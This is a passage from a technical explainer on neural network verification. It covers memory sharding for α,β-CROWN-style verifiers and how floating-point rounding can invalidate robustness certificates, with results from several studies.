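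| 512 | 211.7 MB | 215.7 MB |
| 4,096 | 1,537.3 MB | 1,541.4 MB |

The additional 4 MB come from communication. Both GPUs also worked through the same subproblems, so the second one made the search no faster.

The figure of 1.5 GB is probably too high for the slopes alone, because it nearly equals the peak memory for the larger batch and leaves almost no room for bounds and coefficients. By the earlier formula for slope parameters, 4,096 subproblems need about 25 MB of slopes per bounded quantity, or 0.23 GB for the nine margins of a digit classifier. The 1.5 GB figure may also include gradients and other data that the slope search stores. The conclusion about weights doesn't change, since they are 0.1% of the peak.

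In an early version of the experiment, FSDP appeared to use 27 times less memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced this to unequal workloads. On a single GPU, the verifier automatically enlarged its batches and discarded finished subproblems, while the FSDP version had these features turned off to keep the GPUs synchronized. They then added a setting that makes both versions process the same number of subproblems per round.

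They also ran the competition's two-block vision transformer, which has about 75,000 parameters. It did not work at first, with or without sharding. auto_LiRPA records the network's operations during a trial run with one input, and some operations kept that batch size of 1 permanently. When branch and bound enlarged the batch, the tensor shapes no longer matched. The fix covered three operations:

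- Reshaping, where the first dimension now follows the actual batch size.
- Joining tensors, where the trial run had fixed the number of tensors.
- Creating constant tensors, whose shape now changes with the batch.

After that, ten rounds of branch and bound gave the same bounds as a single GPU. Peak memory was the 1,020 MB per GPU mentioned earlier. Sharding the weights could not have lowered it noticeably, because they take up only 0.3 MB.

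FSDP reduced peak memory from 960 to 930 MB on the medium CIFAR-100 convolutional classifier and raised it from 4,611 to 4,642 MB on the large one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe the result on the large network as the first complete verification of a convolutional competition network under FSDP. However, α-CROWN proved the property before any branching, so the run shows that sharded convolutions work but provides little evidence about branch and bound.

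The study is a preprint, and all its tests used two GPUs and small networks. It reports memory use but no running times, so it is unknown how much time exchanging weights before every layer adds. That time also depends on the hardware. The branch-and-bound experiments ran on a server without a fast direct link between the GPUs, where direct transfers had to be turned off because they made the program hang.

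### Sharding the slopes and the coefficient rows

Vorobyov and Ilyushin name sharding the slopes as the next step, and nobody appears to have published it yet. The communication it would need depends on how the verifier divides the slopes. The following figures are calculated rather than measured.

The simplest way to divide the slopes is by subproblem. Each subproblem has its own slopes, so a GPU that bounds half the subproblems needs only half the slopes. On the six-layer network, memory grew by 0.37 MB per subproblem. If each of two GPUs took 2,048 of the 4,096 subproblems, the peak would fall from 1,537 MB to about 780 MB per GPU, and both would do useful work. The slopes would not have to move between GPUs during the search, but a GPU could send a waiting subproblem to the other to even out the load, which would transfer less than 0.4 MB.

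Copying FSDP more literally would work badly here. If each GPU stored the slopes for half the neurons and fetched the rest when needed, it would have to receive about 0.75 GB, half of the reported 1.5 GB, for every backward pass. Over 100 iterations of the slope search, this adds up to 75 GB for a network with 1.5 MB of weights.

Dividing by subproblem doesn't help with the first bound, because there is only one problem at that stage. The large CIFAR-100 classifier's slopes took more than 4 GB of memory there. The verifier can instead divide the quantities it is bounding among the GPUs. A classifier with 100 classes has 99 margins, each with its own slopes and row of coefficients. One GPU could bound 50 margins and another 49, and they would only have to exchange the finished bounds.

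The same division suits the large matrices for intermediate bounds, whose rows are also independent. For the second block of the vision transformer, each of eight GPUs would store about 35 GB of the matrix for the scores on each side of the bound, or 70 GB for both sides, which would only just fit on an 80 GB GPU. When the pass ends, each GPU sends the others its new bounds, which take up 3.7 MB for all 465,708 scores. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs would instead have to add up partial coefficients, and each of two GPUs would send about 282 GB per side every time.

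A single GPU can process these rows in chunks, so the main benefit of more GPUs here is speed. If the work divided perfectly, eight GPUs would cut the time for the linear layers from about an hour to about seven minutes. All the intermediate bounds of the twelve blocks total about 190 MB, which is little data to exchange in that time.

Slope optimisation adds traffic if the verifier also improves the intermediate bounds. Each bound then affects the final result on other GPUs, so each GPU must return a gradient for every bound it receives. This doubles the exchange to about 380 MB per iteration, or 38 GB over 100 iterations. Keeping the intermediate bounds fixed avoids this traffic.

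Even sharded slopes can be too large for each GPU's memory. Dividing the 1.1 TB of separate slopes for the third block's scores among eight GPUs would leave 141 GB on each. The verifier could instead share slopes between scores, an option that is off by default in MathWorks's interface to α,β-CROWN. If the scores that share slopes are on different GPUs, the GPUs must add up their gradients after each iteration. For one set of 605,184 shared slopes, they would exchange only about 2.4 MB.

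## When rounding error breaks a proof

The bounds in the earlier sections are correct for real numbers, but computers store a limited number of significant bits and round almost every result. A proof can therefore fail to hold for the network it should cover in two separate ways.

The verifier rounds its calculations, so if it reports a lower bound of 0.000001 on a margin, the bound computed without rounding may be slightly below zero. The deployed network also rounds, so it computes a slightly different function from the real-valued one the verifier analysed. Running the verifier at higher precision or in exact arithmetic reduces or removes its rounding errors, but not the network's.

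In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the real-valued network, and practically sound if it bounds every output the deployed program can produce. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) lists α,β-CROWN among seven verifiers that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

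### Why the order of addition matters

The usual 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 significant bits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a number halfway between two representable ones, and the standard rule rounds it back to 16,777,216. Therefore

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

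In an ordinary network the differences are usually far smaller, but they occur in almost every sum. Each output of a linear layer is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products. A GPU splits this sum among many threads, which compute subtotals in parallel and then combine them. How it splits the sum depends on the hardware, the software library and the matrix sizes, including the batch size. An image can therefore get slightly different scores when processed alone than in a batch of ten. If the threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, the scores can even change between runs.

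The order of floating-point operations affects verifiers too, so splitting matrices between two GPUs slightly changed even Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tightest bounds, while FSDP left them unchanged.

### The error of a dot product

The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause, and for a format with p significant bits it equals 2⁻ᵖ. For a dot product of n terms, the computed result differs from the exact one by at most

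nu/(1 − nu) · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

as long as nu is less than 1 and no result is too large or too small for the format. The program rounds each product once, and the product then goes through at most n − 1 additions. So at most n roundings affect it, each changing it by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. This argument doesn't depend on the order of addition, so the bound holds for every order.

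For dot products of length 4,096, the values are:

| Format | Significant bits | u | nu |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| float32 | 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00024 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.00049 | 2 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0039 | 16 |

In float32, the rounding error in a dot product of 4,096 terms is at most 0.00024 times the sum of the absolute values of the products. If every product has size 0.01, that sum is 41 and the error is at most 0.01. The dot product may be close to zero because positive and negative terms can cancel, so the error can be large compared with the result.

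In both 16-bit formats, nu exceeds 1 and the formula no longer applies. Murray uses a slightly tighter factor, (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which is defined for any length. For 4,096 terms, it is 6.4 in float16 and about 8.6 million in bfloat16. An error bound of 6.4 times the sum of the absolute values is useless because the exact result can't exceed that sum.

These figures assume that the program rounds every subtotal to 16 bits. Common accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits. The product of two float16 numbers has at most 22 significant bits, so float32 can store it exactly. If the hardware rounds its 32-bit additions in the standard way, they contribute an error of at most 0.00024 times the sum of the absolute values of the products. Rounding the total to float16 adds a relative error of at most 0.00049. So useful bounds for 16-bit networks are possible in principle, but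 the verifier has to model this hardware, which Murray leaves to future work.

Knowing the order of addition also helps. If a program adds 4,096 products in pairs, then adds the subtotals in pairs, and so on, each product goes through only 12 additions. With 13 roundings instead of 4,096, the factor is 0.0064 even if every subtotal is in float16. The proof would then apply only to programs that add in this order.

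### The first false certificates

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first paper to show that rounding error can make a verified claim false. Jia and Rinard tested two small convolutional classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, using MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates the network into an optimisation problem and passes it to Gurobi. Gurobi works in 64-bit arithmetic, while PyTorch ran the networks in 32-bit.

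From each dataset, Jia and Rinard took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified, with a perturbation radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched the certified box for an image that PyTorch classified differently. They repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution:

| Implementation | False certificates, MNIST (of 32) | False certificates, CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
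|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Jia and Rinard found 82 false certificates in 320 attempts. The Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of them. These figures don't measure how often certificates fail on ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could certify. The other 238 certificates may not all be correct, since many of those searches failed because the solver ran out of time before it could find a suitable starting point.

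CROWN, a looser verifier, was harder to exploit. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its relaxations underestimate the margin by much more than the rounding error, so when it proves a margin positive, the true margin is usually well above zero. This protection fails if an attacker can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a small network for which CROWN issued a certificate that they refuted on all five implementations.

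Verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, does not protect the proof from rounding error, because someone who controls the weights can make the error larger than any fixed allowance.

### Exact proofs about rounded networks

The MIPVerify results reflect both gaps, since Gurobi also rounds. Murray isolated the network's rounding by testing a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and whose code has been formally verified. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the margin between two classes changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. It certifies an input for radius ε if every margin is greater than Lε. With a margin of 2 and L = 5, for example, it certifies a radius of 0.3 because 2 is greater than 1.5. Distances are Euclidean, so the certified region is a ball instead of a box.

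A global Lipschitz constant usually overestimates how much the margin can change near a particular input, so it was unclear whether rounding could produce false certificates. Murray found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers. The certified radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in float32, and from 0.0004 to 0.009 when the same networks ran in float16.

At the certifier's usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, Murray searched around every certified test image, considering only images with ordinary 8-bit pixels, and found no false certificate for the three normally trained networks.

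The exact certifier issued false certificates after Murray altered each network's weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while behaviour in exact arithmetic stayed almost the same. The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The altered Fashion-MNIST network had at least 204 false certificates (2.5% of its total), and the altered CIFAR-10 network had at least 370 (7.9%).

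The practical risk therefore appears small for normally trained float32 networks at these radii. But a verifier that assumes real arithmetic can't distinguish such a network from one with large rounding errors, which matters when the weights come from an untrusted source.

### One network on different machines

Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine that runs them. They started from a verified MNIST classifier and altered it so that certain rounding effects change its predictions. Depending on the environment, one of the altered networks classified either 98.11% or 0.11% of the test images correctly:

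| Batch size | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Flux is a machine learning library for the Julia language. The weights and the test images were the same in all eight cases.

They then ran ten verifier configurations, including four versions of CROWN-based branch and bound, on 100 test images for each altered network. All ten rejected the network in the table, because their bounds happened to cover both of its behaviours. Six wrongly certified images for a second network that is sensitive to the order of addition, and all ten did so for a third. All ten also failed on networks that behave differently in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

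The third network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments, because very few orders of addition trigger the change. Its certificates are false only if the deployed program might use one of those orders. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should cover those orders anyway, since it is hard to list every order a complex system can use.

These networks were constructed deliberately, so the results provide little evidence about how often trained networks fail. But they show that a certificate for a set of weights is incomplete unless it also specifies the number format and the permitted orders of addition.

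### Outward rounding

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by storing an interval in place of each number. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation, so the interval always contains the exact result.

GPUPoly does this for every coefficient in its backward pass. Müller and colleagues report that this doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. It also prevents the use of standard matrix libraries. For the scores in the second block of the 197-token vision transformer, the coefficient matrix would grow from 282 GB to 564 GB for each side of the bound.

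GPUPoly also covers the network's own rounding by moving each product outward to the next representable number before adding it. Müller and colleagues state that the resulting bounds contain every possible result under any rounding mode and any order of addition. Szász and colleagues dispute that this widening is enough, and prove that the technique GPUPoly's rule builds on can miss results from some orders of addition.

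A verifier that rounds down can still produce a lower bound above the program's actual result if it adds numbers in a different order. For example, a float32 program that adds nine ones to 16,777,216, one at a time, loses each 1 to rounding and returns 16,777,216. In a hand calculation using GPUPoly's rule, the verifier lowers each 1 to 0.99999994 and the large number to 16,777,215, and rounds every subtotal down. If it adds the ones first, its lower bound is 16,777,222, which is above the program's result. If it starts with the large number, its lower bound is 16,777,215, which is below the program's result.

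The general dot-product bound covers this case regardless of the order in which the terms are added. For ten terms it allows an error of just over 10, and the program's error is 9.

Outward rounding is sound without that bound if the verifier performs operations in the same order as the deployed program, with the same number format and rounding rule. Szász and colleagues prove this for sums. If the order can vary, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the lowest result, a problem they suspect is NP-hard. Sorting the terms by size doesn't reliably find that order.

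### Explicit error terms

Murray keeps the exact Lipschitz constant and subtracts a separate allowance for the network's rounding. The new condition for each margin is

computed margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input in the ball. A larger Lipschitz constant could not replace these bounds, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close.

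The certifier calculates these terms layer by layer, from input to output. At each layer, it multiplies the accumulated error by slightly more than the maximum factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. It then uses the dot-product bound to add the layer's own rounding error, which is proportional to the size of the values entering the layer. It also checks that no value can exceed the largest number in the format, because overflow would invalidate the error bound.

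The worst-case allowance can be much larger than the actual error. Murray therefore tested a second version that also runs the network in float64 at the input and measures how far the float32 values are from the more precise ones. The table shows the share of test inputs certified for float32 networks:

| Dataset | Ignoring the network's rounding | Worst-case allowance | With float64 measurements |
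|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large relative to the radius. Rounding error grows with the size of the whole input, while the certificate covers only a small change to it. The CIFAR-10 inputs, including the perturbation, have an average length of about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. Network size does not explain the difference, since this EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 percentage points.

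On a series of HIGGS networks, the loss from the worst-case allowance also grew with width, from 0.42 percentage points with 128 neurons per hidden layer to 5.93 with 1,024. The float64 measurements recovered about four fifths of this loss.

Murray also compared this method with GPUPoly on the five image datasets. The next table counts only images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies. "Full 32-bit analysis" is GPUPoly's float32 mode. The column after it uses Murray's modified GPUPoly, which calculates in float64 while allowing for the float32 rounding of the network's products.

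| Dataset | GPUPoly, ignoring the network's rounding | GPUPoly, full 32-bit analysis | GPUPoly, 64-bit analysis of 32-bit products | Lipschitz, with float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1% | 90.5% | 96.7% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.4% | 0.02% | 17.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 0.02% | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.5% | 0% | 52.1% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 70.1% |

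The modified version ignores the float32 rounding of additions, which favors GPUPoly. GPUPoly also had an easier property to prove, since its boxes lie inside the balls used for the Lipschitz certificates. GPUPoly still lost most of its certificates on three of the five datasets. Murray attributes this to where each method allows for rounding. GPUPoly widens every product in the backward pass, and these allowances compound through the layers, whereas the Lipschitz method adds one allowance to the final margin.

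The Lipschitz certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. These times exclude a one-off calculation of 5 to 91 seconds for each image model. All the networks were fully connected ReLU networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours the Lipschitz certifier. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that produced these results.

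In float64, neither tool lost any certificates to rounding. However, that result applies to networks that also run in float64, and a 64-bit analysis alone doesn't cover a network deployed in 32 bits.

### Checking in exact or higher-precision arithmetic

Computing with exact fractions removes the verifier's rounding but can be very slow. Calculating how far the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network can stretch a vector took tens of hours this way. Murray moved the large matrix multiplications to float64 and tracked their error, which reduced the calculation for the whole network to 19.5 seconds. The results matched the exact ones to within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

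Complete verifiers could use an exact optimisation solver, but Jia and Rinard expected this to be too slow for neural networks. The verifier would also have to pass exact bounds to the solver. Even then, the proof would cover only a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep learning library that supported this.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi's exact softmax minimum is a theorem about real numbers, so they checked its implementation with interval arithmetic. They used interval arithmetic only where it took little compute, and ran the large GPU experiments in ordinary floating point. They report that no certified margin was close enough to zero for rounding to change the outcome. Rounding errors in the verifier are therefore unlikely to have affected the results, but this doesn't cover rounding in a deployed transformer.

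A verifier that uses bound propagation with optimised slopes could likewise search for slopes in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, then repeat only the final pass with outward rounding. Every permitted slope gives a sound bound, so rounding errors during the gradient search can lead to worse slopes but can't invalidate the proof. The verifier would also need sound intermediate bounds, and after branch and bound it would have to recheck every subproblem it counted as proved. This approach would reduce the computation needed to protect the verifier from its own rounding, but the network's rounding would still need a separate allowance.

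### Verifying the quantised network

A quantised network stores its weights and values as small integers multiplied by a scale. Integer addition is exact unless the total overflows, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, and 4,096 of them add up to at most about 67 million, far below the limit of about 2.1 billion for a 32-bit integer. A verifier can therefore describe these sums exactly without knowing how the hardware divides the work.

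The network still rounds when it converts the totals back to 8 bits for the next layer. If one step of the 8-bit scale has size 1, then

v − ½ ≤ round(v) ≤ v + ½.

These two lines are a sound relaxation, but they leave a gap of one full step at every neuron, including stable ones that would otherwise need no relaxation. The gaps also widen the ranges in later layers. To close them, branch and bound would have to split on the individual steps.

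Jia and Rinard suggest a related approach for networks that calculate in floating point. If all weights and values are multiples of fixed step sizes, the exact sums are too. If the floating-point error is less than half the distance between neighbouring possible sums, rounding to the nearest one gives the exact result. They also point to binarised networks, which are extremely quantised and already have sound and complete verifiers. In 2020 they considered the training and verification of quantised networks relatively underexplored.

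Other tools verify the program that runs the network by translating it into C code and applying general software verifiers, which can model floating-point operations directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests this approach and notes that software verifiers scale poorly to large networks. According to Murray, its benchmark includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solve few of the instances.

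A proof about the original network doesn't carry over to its quantised version. Some verifiers bound the difference between the two networks' outputs over a whole set of inputs, but Murray notes that these verifiers assume real arithmetic for both networks.

### Bounds in 16 or 8 bits

Verifying a network that runs in 16 bits is a different problem from computing the verifier's own bounds in 16 bits. For networks that run in float16, Murray's certifier and the modified GPUPoly certified nothing. Murray's error model assumes 16-bit accumulation, so this result doesn't rule out useful bounds for hardware that accumulates in 32 bits.

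Computing the bounds in fewer bits would mainly save memory. In float16, the 282 GB coefficient matrix would take 141 GB, but storing intervals for outward rounding would bring it back to 282 GB. The bounds would also be looser, because each rounding error can be 8,192 times as large as in float32. Even in float32, GPUPoly lost nearly all its certificates on four of the five datasets.

A verifier could instead calculate in 32 bits and use float16 only to store the coefficients. Rounding to float16 changes each coefficient by at most 0.05%, except for extremely small ones. To cover this error, the verifier could multiply each coefficient's absolute value by the largest absolute value its neuron can take, add up the results, and widen the bound by 0.05% of the total. That would need one extra number per row instead of a second matrix. However, the sum ignores cancellation between terms, so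 with 151,296 coefficients per row the extra width could be larger than the margin. This calculation follows from the error model, and none of the studies above tests it. With 8-bit floating-point formats, which keep only a few significant bits, the extra width would be many times larger.

### Softmax and long sums

Transformers add operations that Murray's theory doesn't cover. The theory requires activation functions that, like ReLU, cause no rounding, which excludes softmax and GELU. Murray expects residual connections and activation functions that cause rounding to each add one more term to the error bound.

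Softmax is sensitive to errors in the attention scores because it exponentiates them. Suppose the head dimension is 64 and the absolute values of the products in a score add up to 10 after scaling. With float16 accumulation, the dot-product bound allows an error of 0.32 in each score, which can change an attention weight by a factor of up to 1.9. With float32 accumulation, the factor is at most 1.0001. These figures cover only the errors in the scores, not the rounding inside softmax.

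Softmax software usually subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, as *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) describes for PyTorch and TensorFlow. This doesn't change the weights in exact arithmetic, and in float16 it prevents the overflow that would otherwise occur for scores above about 11. But if a score is more than about 17 below the largest, its exponential rounds to zero in float16, whereas real-valued softmax never gives a weight of zero.

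Rounding also breaks the rule that attention weights sum to one, which several verifiers use to tighten their bounds. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that no floating-point format can represent one third exactly. In float16 the nearest number is about 0.33325, so three equal weights sum to 0.99976. If all three values are 10, the output is about 9.998 before any further rounding, but a verifier that uses the rule would conclude that it is exactly 10. A sound verifier would have to allow for this difference.

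The sum of the exponentials and the weighted sum of the values both have one term per token, so their error bounds grow with the length of the text. For a million tokens, n·u (the number of terms times the unit roundoff) is about 0.06 even in float32. Knowing that the program adds in blocks or pairs would reduce these bounds considerably.

*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) bounds the rounding error of attention by tracking it from the scores through softmax to the weighted sum. The bound omits terms that are quadratic or higher in the rounding error, so it is an approximation for small errors and not a strict guarantee.

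*TAO* (2025) calculates rounding bounds for individual operations, including layer normalisation and matrix multiplication, in BERT-large and an 8-billion-parameter language model. It uses these bounds to check whether different devices have computed an operation correctly, which doesn't require bounds over a set of inputs. The bounds ignore rounding errors made while calculating them, and they aren't carried from one operation to the next because, according to the paper, this is impractical for deep networks.
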